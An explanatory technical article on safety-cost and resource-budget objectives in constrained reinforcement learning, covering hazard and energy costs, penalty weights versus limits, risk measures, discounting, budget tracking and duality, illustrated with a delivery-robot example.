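# Safety and resource-use objectives for reinforcement-learning agents on long-horizon tasks

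## Task reward, safety cost and resource use

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts shifts toward actions that score higher. Engineers use this method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models that carry out long tasks with web searches and other tools. Safety and resource-use objectives are requirements on how the software does a task. For example, a delivery robot should reach the door without driving through a danger zone or draining its battery, and a language model should answer a question without running up a large bill. If the score covers only the task itself, training doesn't teach the software to avoid danger or waste.

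### Agents, episodes and success

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory guide to the field, starts with an agent, such as a robot, and the environment it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may show only part of the environment, and takes an action. The environment then changes and the agent receives a reward. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters. Some policies always give the same action for a given observation, while others assign a probability to each possible action and draw one at random according to those probabilities.

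An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and its length in steps is the horizon. The horizon can be long even when an episode lasts only seconds. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small humanoid robot to walk in simulated episodes of 24 seconds. The robot made 100 decisions a second, so a full episode had 2,400 actions.

Task reward is the number an agent receives for doing the task itself. A designer can give it all at the end, say 20 points for a delivered parcel, or spread it out, with a small bonus for each metre of progress. The rewards of an episode add up to its return. Chance affects the environment and often the policy, so episodes seldom unfold the same way. Training therefore maximises the expected return, which is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. Many algorithms also discount rewards,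 multiplying each one by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less.

Success rate is a much coarser measure. It is the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task, and for language-model agents it is usually called accuracy. A robot that delivers 90 parcels in 100 attempts has a success rate of 90%, regardless of which roads it took or how much charge it used.

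### Cost as a second number

Cost is a number that software records at each step, separately from task reward, to represent danger (hazard cost) or consumption (resource cost). In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued for this separation and built it into Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The robots move among danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. At every step, the simulator returns the task reward and, in a separate field, a cost for each kind of unsafe contact and a combined cost. By default, the cost is 1 if the robot does something unsafe at that step and 0 otherwise.

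A handful of formulas cover most of what researchers record. In the table, k is a weight that the designer picks.

| What the cost measures | Cost at one step |
|---|---|
| Contact with a hazard | k if the agent touches it, otherwise 0 |
| Closeness to the centre of a hazard zone | k × max(0, 1 − distance/radius) |
| Speeding, yes or no | k if speed > speed limit, otherwise 0 |
| Speeding, by how much | k × max(0, speed − speed limit) |
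| Motor effort | sum over the motors of torque² |
| Mechanical power | sum over the joints of \|torque × joint speed\| |
| Time or number of tool calls | 1 for each step or call |
| Text produced | number of tokens |

The hazard and speed formulas appear in this form in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much faster benchmark in the same line as Safety Gym. The proximity formula gives a cost of k at the centre of a zone, 0.5k halfway out, and 0 from the edge onward. A robot that clips the rim therefore incurs almost no cost, while the yes-or-no version gives it the same cost as one that drives through the middle.

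The two speed formulas differ in the same way. The four-legged robot in CRAX has a limit of 2.62 metres per second at the easiest level. The yes-or-no form, which is the benchmark's default, assigns the same cost to 2.7 and 5 metres per second, while the graded form assigns about thirty times as much to 5 as to 2.7. A yes-or-no cost is easy to interpret, since with k = 1 the total is the number of steps with a violation. A graded cost shows more about how serious each violation was, but a total of 3 could mean many minor violations or a few serious ones.

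Energy use is harder to measure because a simulated robot has no real battery, so designers use quantities available in the simulator instead. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, a standard simulated running task, subtracts 0.1 times the squared size of the action from the reward for forward speed, so doubling every motor command quadruples the penalty. The robot-learning library mjlab offers a similar term, the sum of squared actuator forces. Squaring has some basis in physics. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) uses squared torque (turning force at a joint) because heat loss in a motor is proportional to it.

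Mechanical power is the main alternative. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021) multiplies torque by joint speed at each of a robot's 12 motors and adds up the results. Huang and colleagues take absolute values before adding, so that a braking joint counts as using energy and cannot cancel another joint's work. In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025), Peri, Perincherry and colleagues object that mechanical power misses part of the battery load. A robot holding a deep crouch has zero mechanical power because its joints are still, but its motors keep drawing current. Peri, Perincherry and colleagues instead sum absolute torques, since current is proportional to torque, and concede that this ignores differences between motors and gears.

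"Energy" can mean four different things in four papers, and a policy that reduces one may do little to reduce the others. None of the four measures the whole machine's energy use. Huang and colleagues count only the motors' energy use because, they say, friction and heat losses are too hard to quantify.

Costs for language-model agents look simpler because a computer can count them exactly. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, and a tool call is a request to an outside program such as a search engine. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), every step has two costs: 1 for a successful tool call, and the number of tokens the model wrote. The system subtracts each cost from its own budget, which is a limit on something the agent uses up. If an agent with 10 calls and 4,000 tokens left makes one successful search and writes 300 tokens, it then has 9 calls and 3,700 tokens left.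 *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts a price on each call, so the choice of tool matters as well as the number of calls, and gives every task a hard budget.

In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, failed tool calls do not count against the tool budget, though writing them still uses tokens. An operator whose supplier bills for failed calls would need a formula that counts them.

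### Two routes for one delivery

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel across a site and can choose between two routes. A delivery earns 20 points, and each unit of energy used subtracts 1.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the delivery | 20 | 20 |
| Energy used | 8 | 14 |
| Score (delivery minus energy) | 12 | 6 |
| Steps in the hazard zone (hazard cost) | 3 | 0 |
| Success rate | 100% | 100% |

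Both routes have the same success rate, because the parcel always arrives. The short route scores higher, 12 against 6, because the score includes energy but leaves out the three steps in the hazard zone. A robot trained on this score would drive through the zone on every trip, even without a malfunction or a flaw in the learning algorithm.

### Penalties and limits

One remedy is to subtract the hazard cost too. The agent then maximises

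reward − λ × cost

where λ (lambda) is a fixed weight and the amount subtracted is the penalty. Energy already enters the delivery score in this way, with a weight of 1. With a hazard penalty added, the short route is worth 12 − 3λ and the long route stays at 6. At λ = 1 the short route still wins, by 9 to 6. The two are equal at λ = 2, and any larger weight sends the robot the long way round.

The alternative is to leave the reward alone and set a limit, d, on the total cost:

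maximise the expected total reward, subject to: expected total cost ≤ d

With d = 0 only the long route qualifies, so its score of 6 is the best available. With d = 3 both routes qualify, and the robot may take the short one. Researchers call this model a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the usual model for the field. It allows several costs, each with its own limit, and exceeding a limit is called a violation. Designers can also limit quantities other than the expected total cost, such as the probability of a bad episode.

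A single problem can include both penalties and limits. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) maximises a weighted sum of objectives with a fixed limit on each safety cost. The delivery robot's operator could do the same by keeping energy in the score and limiting hazard steps. Some combinations of limits are impossible to meet. If the operator allowed no hazard steps and capped energy at 10 units, neither route would meet both limits, however long the robot trained.

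OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the benchmark, compares fixed penalties with limits using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed, reckless driving becomes profitable when the fare is high enough. The designer can instead set an acceptable collision rate and have the training procedure raise the fine until the car meets that rate. A penalty weight that training adjusts in this way is called a Lagrange multiplier.

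A designer usually knows what outcome is acceptable but not which λ will produce it. Ray and colleagues note that no formula converts a safety requirement into the right weight before training starts. If λ is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The threshold of 2 in the delivery example is easy to find because there are only two routes and all their numbers are known, whereas in a real task the agent has to discover the routes through training.

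Peri and colleagues show how hard it can be to choose a weight for energy use. They trained a simulated dog to run, with several weights on torque. Weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 produced similar returns but different amounts of torque, so returns alone gave no reason to prefer the policies that used less. At 0.1 the dog crawled instead of running, and its return fell sharply. Yet 0.1 worked well when the task was walking, so a weight that suits one task can be too high for another, even with the same body.

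Limits still need tuning, although their advocates sometimes write as if they don't. Huang and colleagues searched through candidate energy limits, with each search taking about four hours of computing, and settled on 60 joules per 24-second episode for walking at 0.1 metres per second and 80 joules at 0.2. The advantage is that these limits have a physical meaning. An engineer can compare 60 joules over 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts, with what a battery can supply, but has no similar reference for a torque weight of 0.01.

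Ray and colleagues also address a deeper objection, that constraints only move the difficulty from the reward to the cost. Somebody has to write the cost function, and a badly written one leaves the agent unsafe even when it stays within every limit. They reply, partly as conjecture, that people could learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn reward functions, and that prohibitions should carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a cost for striking a person applies to both tasks. This is a reasonable argument for writing the reward and cost functions separately, but it doesn't show that a particular cost function is right. In the delivery example, a hazard that nobody had marked on the map would still have a cost of 0.

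### How cost differs from task accuracy

An evaluator can judge task success from the final state, for example by checking whether the parcel is at the door. Safety cost and resource use accumulate during the episode, and the final state may not show them. This is one reason not to treat them as further kinds of accuracy and report them as percentages. Even small amounts add up on long tasks. A cost of 0.01 per step comes to 24 over the 2,400 steps of the walking robot's episode.

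The same problem affects training when success is the only objective. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes it for language models that reason step by step. An objective that depends only on the probability of success does not distinguish early solutions from late ones, so a correct answer after 200 tokens earns the same reward as one after 20,000. The paper therefore uses a reward that favours early solutions. In the delivery example, training on success alone would not favour one route over another, and chance would decide which one the robot settled on.

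Tomilin and colleagues illustrate the difference in CRAX with one episode of a navigation task. A policy from an algorithm that ignores safety cost reached 33 goals but cut straight through hazards, while a policy from an algorithm that accounts for cost reached 31 and went around most of them. This is only one episode, but judged by goal counts alone, the two policies would seem nearly equal, with the first slightly better.

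Safety cost also has an acceptable level, unlike success, which has none below 100%. Ray and colleagues call this level a saturation point, because once a system meets its safety requirement, lowering the cost further no longer makes it usefully safer. They therefore rank any agent that meets the limits above any agent that breaks them, and compare reward only between agents that both meet or both break the limits. Under a cost limit of 0, the long route, which scores 6, would rank above the short route even if the short route scored 1,000.

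How strict the cost limit should be depends on the application. Tomilin and colleagues contrast driving, where pedestrians and imperfect sensors make perfect safety impossible in some situations, with control of a nuclear reactor, which leaves no margin for error. Their default limit is a total cost of 25 per episode, and they also trained one algorithm with limits of 15 and 35. Lowering the limit to 15 reduced reward by considerably more than raising it to 35 increased it. Gu, Yang and colleagues warn that a loose cost function may fail to keep the agent safe, and that a limit of zero may make it perform badly at its task.

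Setting an acceptable level makes more sense for hazards than for resources. Some resources do have a clear limit, such as a battery that must last one shift or a fixed token allowance for a task, and charge left over at the end of the shift may be worth nothing. Often, though, every unit saved has some value. Peri and colleagues mention a commercial four-legged robot that runs for only one to four hours on a charge, and they want to use as little energy as possible while still completing the task. No fixed limit exactly expresses this priority of completing the task first and saving energy second. An operator who pays by the token is in the same position.

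Finally, failed episodes can also incur costs. Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route through the hazard zone, then loses the parcel just before reaching the door. It earns no reward, uses 8 units of energy and spends three steps in the hazard zone, so its score is −8 and its hazard cost is 3. The success rate counts this episode as a failure, just as it would if the robot had never left the depot. Some benchmarks also add a cost for the failure itself. In one CRAX task, a two-legged robot has to step between hazard zones and incurs an extra cost if it falls over.

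Failed episodes are most common early in training. They hardly matter in a simulator, but each one can do damage on a real machine. Ray and colleagues therefore divide the total safety cost of the whole training run by its number of steps, instead of evaluating only the finished policy.

The way an evaluator averages matters for the same reason. Suppose the robot attempts the short route 100 times and half the attempts end in the ditch. The average hazard cost is 3 per attempt, and it is still 3 if the evaluator counts only the successful episodes. But the robot has spent 300 steps in the hazard zone to deliver 50 parcels, which is 6 steps per parcel delivered.

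## Limits on cost over a long episode

The usual constrained problem limits a policy's expected total cost, but there are other ways to turn a long series of per-step costs into a requirement. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven, and other papers add more. The choice of formulation can matter as much as the size of the limit.

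Suppose the delivery robot has a hazard limit of 1. As before, the short route scores 12 with a hazard cost of 3, and the long route scores 6 with none. The robot may choose between them at random on each trip. In the table, c(t) is the hazard cost at step t, C is the total for the episode, E is the expected value, and P is the probability.

| What the limit of 1 applies to | Formula | Most trips allowed by the short route | Mean score |
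|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | c(t) ≤ 1 for every t | all | 12 |
| Expected total | E[C] ≤ 1 | 1 in 3 | 8 |
| Probability of exceeding the limit | P(C > 1) ≤ 10% | 1 in 10 | 6.6 |
| Average of the worst 10% of episodes | CVaR(C) ≤ 1 | 1 in 30 | 6.2 |
| Every episode, with certainty | P(C ≤ 1) = 1 | none | 6 |

### Five readings of the same limit

A limit on the expected total applies to the average over all episodes. If the robot takes the short route one time in three, its mean hazard cost is exactly 1 and its mean score is (12 + 6 + 6)/3 = 8. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule for mixing two options whose costs lie on either side of a limit. The share of the costlier option is (limit − lower cost)/(higher cost − lower cost), which here is (1 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1/3. The policy meets the limit even though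 a third of the episodes have a cost of 3, three times the limit, and the rest have a cost of 0.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives a starker example with a limit of 25, the default in several benchmarks. A policy with no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten has a mean cost of 10. This mean is well within the limit, although one episode in ten incurs four times the limit.

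The strictest reading requires every episode to stay within the limit with probability one, or "almost surely" in mathematical terms. Only the long route, which scores 6, then qualifies. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, defend this reading with the example of landing an aircraft, where a 99% chance of staying safe may not be enough. This requirement usually lowers task reward, as Wachi and colleagues point out, and sometimes no policy can satisfy it. If a gust of wind had even a very small chance of pushing the robot into the hazard zone from each route, neither route would qualify.

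A limit on probability allows a stated share of bad episodes. With a tolerance of 10%, the robot may take the short route on one trip in ten, for a mean score of 6.6. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, call this a value-at-risk constraint, after the measure used in finance. The constraint does not limit how bad the bad episodes can be, so the robot could still take the short route on one trip in ten if that route had a hazard cost of 300.

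Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes severity into account. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, define it as the expected cost over the worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 10%. For that average to stay at 1, the short route can make up only a third of the worst tenth of trips, or one trip in 30 overall. At a hazard cost of 300, it could make up only one trip in 3,000. The share is adjustable, and at 100% CVaR is the mean. As the share shrinks toward zero, CVaR approaches the worst case.

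A policy that meets a CVaR limit also meets the probability limit with the same tolerance, and the expected-cost limit. An expected-cost limit guarantees much less about the worst episodes. Keswani and colleagues show that the average cost over the worst share of episodes is at most the limit divided by that share, apart from estimation error, so a mean limit of 25 still allows an average of 250 over the worst 10%.

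Limits on rare events have a practical drawback, which is that developers rarely see the events. If one episode in 1,000 exceeds the limit, a batch of 100 test episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no violation at all. The CVaR of the worst 1% would rest on a single episode in that batch. Tangri and Calliess show that direct estimates of both quantities become unstable as the tolerance shrinks. They use a stricter condition instead, based on the mean and variance of all the episodes:

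(1/ε − 1) × variance of C ≤ (limit − mean of C)²

Here ε is the tolerated probability, and the mean must not exceed the limit. Any policy that meets this condition also meets the probability limit, whatever the shape of the cost distribution. At a tolerance of 10%, the delivery robot could then use the short route on only about 1.2% of trips. Most of the permitted risk goes unused, but the estimate is steadier.

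A limit on the cost of each step restricts how intense a cost is but not how long it lasts. Each step in the hazard zone costs 1, so a per-step limit of 1 lets the robot take the short route on every trip, or even stay in the zone indefinitely. Wachi and colleagues also describe a version in which the limit changes from step to step, which suits a car passing through different speed zones. A weaker version restricts only the expected cost at each step.

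Several recent papers on hazards allow no violations at any step. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) drops the expected-cost limit because individual trajectories can be unsafe even when the best policy meets the limit, and because the right limit varies between tasks. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, likewise require the agent to stay out of failure states at all times. A robot speeding toward a wall may already be unable to stop before hitting it, so the agent must stay in states from which it can still avoid failure, whatever disturbance comes next.

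Most of these distinctions disappear when the limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so an expected total of zero means that every step of every episode has a cost of zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this fact to express a ban on unsafe states as an ordinary expected-cost limit. Only the probability limit still differs, because a 10% tolerance allows some episodes to have a cost above zero.

The designer also has to decide when the limit starts to apply. SB-TRPO applies its limit to the finished policy and assumes that violations during training do no harm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the expected-total limit but requires every policy the agent tries during learning to meet it. This requirement is much stricter, and the method needs prior knowledge good enough to identify at least one safe policy at the start.

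### Discounting late costs

Many algorithms discount costs as well as rewards. With a discount factor γ, the expected-total limit becomes

E[c(0) + γc(1) + γ²c(2) + …] ≤ d

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of the same cost at the start. A limit on discounted cost can therefore allow a much higher total cost over a long episode. For example, a robot might stay safe for the first 138 steps of a 1,000-step episode and then drive through hazards, at a cost of 1 per step, for the remaining 862. Its total cost would be 862, but its discounted cost would be just under 25, so it would meet a discounted limit of 25.

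*ACPO* (2023), which presents a training method for long-run average costs, objects to discounted safety costs because they favour policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. The mismatch between discounted and undiscounted totals is easy to miss because experiments often use both. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, for example, the algorithms learn from discounted costs, but the evaluation adds up the costs without discounting.

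Discounting can distort resource use too. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes an agent on a line of six positions, with the goal at the far end. Suppose the five moves to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while pushing against the wall at the start costs 1 each time. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 15 and pushing forever has infinite cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the goal costs about 11.4 and pushing forever costs 10, so an agent minimising discounted cost would never leave the wall. At 0.99, reaching the goal again costs less than pushing forever, so a careful choice of discount factor can avoid this problem.

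A discounted limit is exactly right for tasks that have a constant chance of ending after each step. Rao and colleagues interpret the discount factor as the probability that the episode continues. If a task has a 1% chance of ending after every step, the average episode lasts 100 steps, and the discounted sum with γ = 0.99 equals the expected total cost before the episode ends. For a delivery that reliably takes 1,000 steps, the same discounting would give too little weight to late hazards, which matter as much as early ones.

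### Averages and small risks

For tasks with no natural end, designers can limit the long-run average cost per step. This limit needs no horizon or discount factor, and late costs count as much as early ones. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, give the example of a wireless transmitter that minimises average power while keeping average delay within bounds. They also note that a policy can meet a discounted limit and still exceed the corresponding bound on the long-run average.

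A long-run average can hide a dangerous period. If an agent spends its first 1,000 steps in a hazard zone and then stays out of it forever, its long-run average hazard cost is zero. An average limit suits a quantity that matters only in aggregate, such as a plant's annual electricity bill, but not serious harm that can happen within a single hour.

Averages per step can also make a risk look smaller than it is. If every step carries a probability p of an accident, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one accident in T steps is

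1 − (1 − p)^T

With p = 0.1%, this comes to about 10% over 100 steps, 63% over 1,000, and 91% over the walking robot's 2,400 actions. A per-step limit of 0.1% would therefore let most long episodes end in an accident, even though most people would probably consider it cautious.

The designer can instead start from the acceptable risk for the episode and work backward to a limit for each step. Wachi and colleagues use Boole's inequality, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps below 1%, it is enough to keep each step's risk below 0.001%, even if the steps are not independent. The limit per step has to shrink as the episode gets longer, so for 2,000 steps it would be 0.0005%.

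The inequality can also be overly conservative, because dangerous steps tend to cluster. On the short delivery route, the robot enters the hazard zone once and stays for three steps. An operator who wanted at most a 30% chance of entering the zone could cap the expected number of hazard steps at 0.3. That cap would meet the 30% limit, but it would allow the short route on only 10% of trips instead of the acceptable 30%.

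### Remaining budget as part of the state

When a limit covers a whole episode, the right action may depend on how much of the limit the agent has already used. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, illustrate this with two paths that cross inside a hazard zone. Each path stays within the limit on time in the zone, but a robot that switches paths at the crossing can exceed it, because its route may combine the longer hazardous part of each path. The robot's position and surroundings at the crossing are the same whichever path it took there, so a policy given only this information cannot determine which continuation is safe.

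The remedy is to add the remaining budget, b, to the information the policy receives. It starts at the limit d and falls as the agent incurs costs:

b(t+1) = b(t) − cost(t), with b(0) = d

The episode meets its limit if b never falls below zero. This turns a requirement on the whole episode into a rule that no step may use more than is left. The state once again contains everything that matters for the next decision, as a Markov decision process requires.

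Suppose the delivery robot makes three trips per shift and has a hazard allowance of 3 for the whole shift. A policy that does not receive the remaining allowance as input might take the short route with probability one third on each trip. It would average 8 points per trip, but about 26% of shifts would include two or three short trips and exceed the allowance. A policy that receives the remaining allowance can take the short route exactly once per shift, which also averages 8 points per trip and never exceeds the allowance. If the short route saved more energy on some trips than on others, the robot could use its allowance on the trip with the largest saving.

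When costs are discounted, the remaining allowance is divided by the discount factor γ after each subtraction, giving b(t+1) = (b(t) − cost(t))/γ, because a cost at the next step counts for less than the same cost now. With γ = 0.99, an unspent allowance therefore grows by about 1% per step, so an allowance of 1 grows to about 152 after 500 steps. Batteries do not behave this way, and it is hard to think of a hazard that does. In their Sauté RL experiments, Sootla and colleagues set the cost discount factor to 1, which restores plain subtraction.

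Giving a policy its budget as an input predates Sauté RL. In an ordinary constrained problem, the designer fixes the limit before training. Carrara and colleagues build on budgeted Markov decision processes, which Boutilier and Lu introduced in 2016 so that an operator could change the budget after training. The policy receives a budget and chooses both an action and the budget for the next step. It allocates expected cost rather than subtracting each cost as it occurs. With an allowance of 1, the delivery policy could assign 3 to one trip in three and 0 to the others, which would meet the limit on average but not on every trip.

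Sauté RL subtracts actual costs from a remaining budget, which is one of the policy's inputs. Once the budget falls below zero, the agent receives a very large penalty at every step, infinite in the theory and finite in the software. Because the policy takes the budget as an input, it can learn to be careful as the budget runs low. When Sootla and colleagues removed that input in one simulated task, the agent left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task, apparently out of caution.

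Some versions are less strict. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) replaces exact subtraction with a softer form of tracking that meets the limit in expectation. Yu and colleagues track the accumulated violation of a long-run average limit, so steps under the limit can offset earlier steps over it. Their penalty rises gradually with the accumulated violation. Offsetting makes sense for average delay in a network, where a quiet hour can make up for a busy one, but not for robot collisions, since careful driving afterward does not undo the damage.

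Tracking the remaining budget adds one number to the state for each limit, and Sootla and colleagues warn that the larger state may slow learning. The agent also has to know each cost soon after incurring it. If an outside service sends its bill at the end of the month, the tracked budget will be wrong for most of the month.

### One limit over many budgets

Operators often want one policy to work under different budgets. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents to do this, telling them their total and remaining budget at every turn. They warn against pooling the budgets under a single limit during training, because the policy can then exceed the tight budgets and compensate by staying well under the loose ones.

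For example, suppose half the tasks allow 5 tool calls and half allow 20, for an average budget of 12.5. An agent that always makes 12 calls stays below that average, but it exceeds the small budget by 7 calls and leaves 8 of the large one unused. Telling the agent its budget is not enough, because the pooled limit gives it no reason to behave differently.

Counting over-budget episodes instead of averaging their costs doesn't help either. Suppose the designer uses ten equally common budgets and allows 10% of all episodes to go over. The agent can exceed the tightest budget every time, keep to the other nine, and still meet the limit. Someone who always uses the tightest budget would see every episode go over. Lamb and colleagues therefore limit the violation rate separately at each budget.

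The same thing happens when a limit applies to the average over different starting conditions. In a simulated double-pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues found that policies trained with a limit on average cost favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The average was within the limit, but the costs of individual episodes varied widely. A delivery company could get a similar result if its robots operated safely in one neighbourhood and dangerously in another. Separate limits for each group prevent this if the designer knows which groups matter and has enough episodes from each to measure its cost.

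### Hazards and consumables

The literature often uses "budget" for hazards as well as resources, and the mathematics is the same for both. But a battery charge or a token allowance is meant to be used, and an agent that fails its task with half its tokens left may have used too few. Exposure to a hazard is undesirable even within the limit, so using less of the allowance is usually better.

A constrained policy maximises task reward within the limit, so it will use any hazard allowance that increases reward. With a limit of 3 per trip, the delivery robot takes the short route every time. Carrara and colleagues have the policy choose the lower-cost option when two options have equal reward, but this tie-break would not stop the robot from accepting more danger for slightly more reward. A designer who wants less exposure than the limit allows has to specify that in the objective, for example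 by adding a hazard penalty to the reward.

The right limit for a consumable resource usually depends on how the resource runs out. If a robot's battery must last a shift, the limit should apply to every episode, because low average use on other days won't keep the robot from running out of power today. A monthly token bill covers thousands of episodes, and a few expensive ones may not matter if the average is low, so a limit on the expected total is reasonable.

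Hazards often have no such natural allowance. SB-TRPO notes that most earlier work on safe reinforcement learning uses positive cost limits, and argues for a limit of zero where an agent must never enter an unsafe state. There seems to be little reason to allow 25 collisions per episode rather than 10 or 40, except that a benchmark uses 25. A running budget is appropriate for exposures that do have a meaningful tolerance, such as heat or vibration that gradually wears out a part. Where zero risk is impossible, as in driving, someone has to choose an acceptable probability of harm. That probability should cover the whole trip or the machine's whole working life, because a per-step figure will look small at almost any level of danger.

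## Mathematical results on penalties and constraints

Penalties are easier to train with than limits, because standard algorithms already maximise a single number, but even a well-chosen penalty cannot always replace a limit. Under mild conditions, some penalty weight makes the best penalised value equal to the best value under the limit, yet an agent trained with that weight may still learn the wrong policy.

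### The Lagrangian and zero duality gap

The Lagrangian connects the two problems. For a policy π, a weight λ of at least zero and a limit d, it is

L(π, λ) = expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

This is the penalised score with λ × d added back. The added amount is the same for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. A policy at the limit now keeps its full reward, a policy over the limit loses points, and a policy under it gains some.

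Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach with weight λ. For a policy within the limit, L is at least as large as the reward, so for every weight, g(λ) is an upper bound on the best reward achievable within the limit. The dual problem is to find the weight that gives the lowest upper bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best reward achievable within the limit.

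If the delivery robot's expected hazard limit is 1, L is 12 − 2λ on the short route and 6 + λ on the long route.

| λ | Route with the higher L | Ceiling g(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | short | 12 |
| 1 | short | 10 |
| 2 | tie | 8 |
| 3 | long | 9 |
| 4 | long | 10 |

The lowest ceiling is 8, at λ = 2. The best policy under the expected limit, which takes the short route on one trip in three, also scores 8, so the gap is zero.

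Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this holds for any constrained problem with discounted totals if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy is strictly feasible, meaning that it stays strictly below every limit. The long route is strictly feasible here because its cost is 0 and the limit is 1.

Expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, and problems without that property often have a gap. The proof therefore uses how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in these frequencies. For any two policies, every weighted average of their frequencies is achieved by some policy. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit on expected cost, and this concavity closes the gap.

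For the delivery robot, this function is 6 + 2d until the limit d reaches 3, then stays at 12. Its slope is the optimal multiplier, which is 2 while the limit is below 3, so each extra unit of hazard allowance in that range adds 2 points.

The result depends on letting the policy randomise. If the operator requires the same route for every trip, the best score within a limit of 1 drops to 6. The lowest ceiling stays at 8, which leaves a gap of 2.

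Operators may have good reasons to insist on deterministic policies. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the Reward Hypothesis*, notes that randomised decisions raise questions of accountability and are hard to explain. But ruling out randomisation makes the problem much harder to compute. When randomised policies are allowed, a constrained problem with finitely many states and actions is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. For deterministic policies, even checking whether any policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

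The proof uses a constrained problem to express the question of whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return home. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it leaves home, with a discount factor of one half. A full tour of N points gives a total of 1/(1 − 0.5^N), and a deterministic policy can reach that total only by making a full tour. Requiring the total to equal this number is therefore the same as requiring a tour.

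### Why the right weight can give the wrong policy

Below λ = 2, the penalised robot always takes the short route, which breaks the limit. Above 2, it always takes the long route and scores 6 when it could have averaged 8. At exactly 2, both routes and every mixture of them tie for the best penalised score, so maximising that score gives the robot no reason to choose the one-in-three mixture over always taking the short route or always taking the long one.

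The optimal multiplier is 2 for every limit between 0 and 3. With a limit of 0.3, the robot should take the short route on one trip in ten, and with a limit of 2.7, on nine trips in ten. The multiplier is the same in both cases, so the robot cannot determine from it which limit applies.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that every policy that is optimal under the limit is also optimal for the penalised problem at the optimal multiplier, but a policy that is optimal for the penalised problem may not solve the constrained one. If the penalised problem has only one optimal policy, that policy also solves the constrained problem, so the fixed weight works.

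Szepesvári explains why ties are common. A problem with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained problem may have only randomised ones. If a weight makes a randomised policy optimal, some deterministic policy must be equally good under that weight, even though it breaks the limit or earns less reward than the limit allows.

Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each option a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she plays, so she can always play rock without doing worse until Bob notices and switches to paper. Bob can exploit any strategy except an even mix of the three. Similarly, the constrained optimum is the policy that would still do well if somebody readjusted the multiplier in response to it, which doesn't happen when the multiplier is fixed.

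In another of Szepesvári's examples, the best policy depends on where episodes begin. An agent that starts on the left can stay and receive nothing, or move right and receive 1 point of task reward and −1 of a second reward. An agent that starts on the right has no choice and receives 1 of each. Only the first step counts, and the expected second reward must be at least zero. If 60% of episodes begin on the left, the agent should move in two-thirds of those episodes. If 75% do, it should move in one-third of them, and if all do, it should never move.

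So the best behaviour on the left depends on how often episodes begin on the right, where the agent has nothing to decide. No single reward can produce this dependence, because an ordinary problem always has a policy that is optimal from every starting point.

### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show the same failure in an ordinary-sounding task. An agent has to watch two regions, R1 and R2, separated by a space, R0. From R0 it must move to R1 or R2, and from either region it can stay or return to R0. It has to spend at least a third of its time in R1, at least a third in R2, and as much of the remaining time as possible in R0.

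One solution is for the agent to toss a fair coin at every step. It then spends a third of its time in each place. No policy can do better, because the two requirements take up two-thirds of the time.

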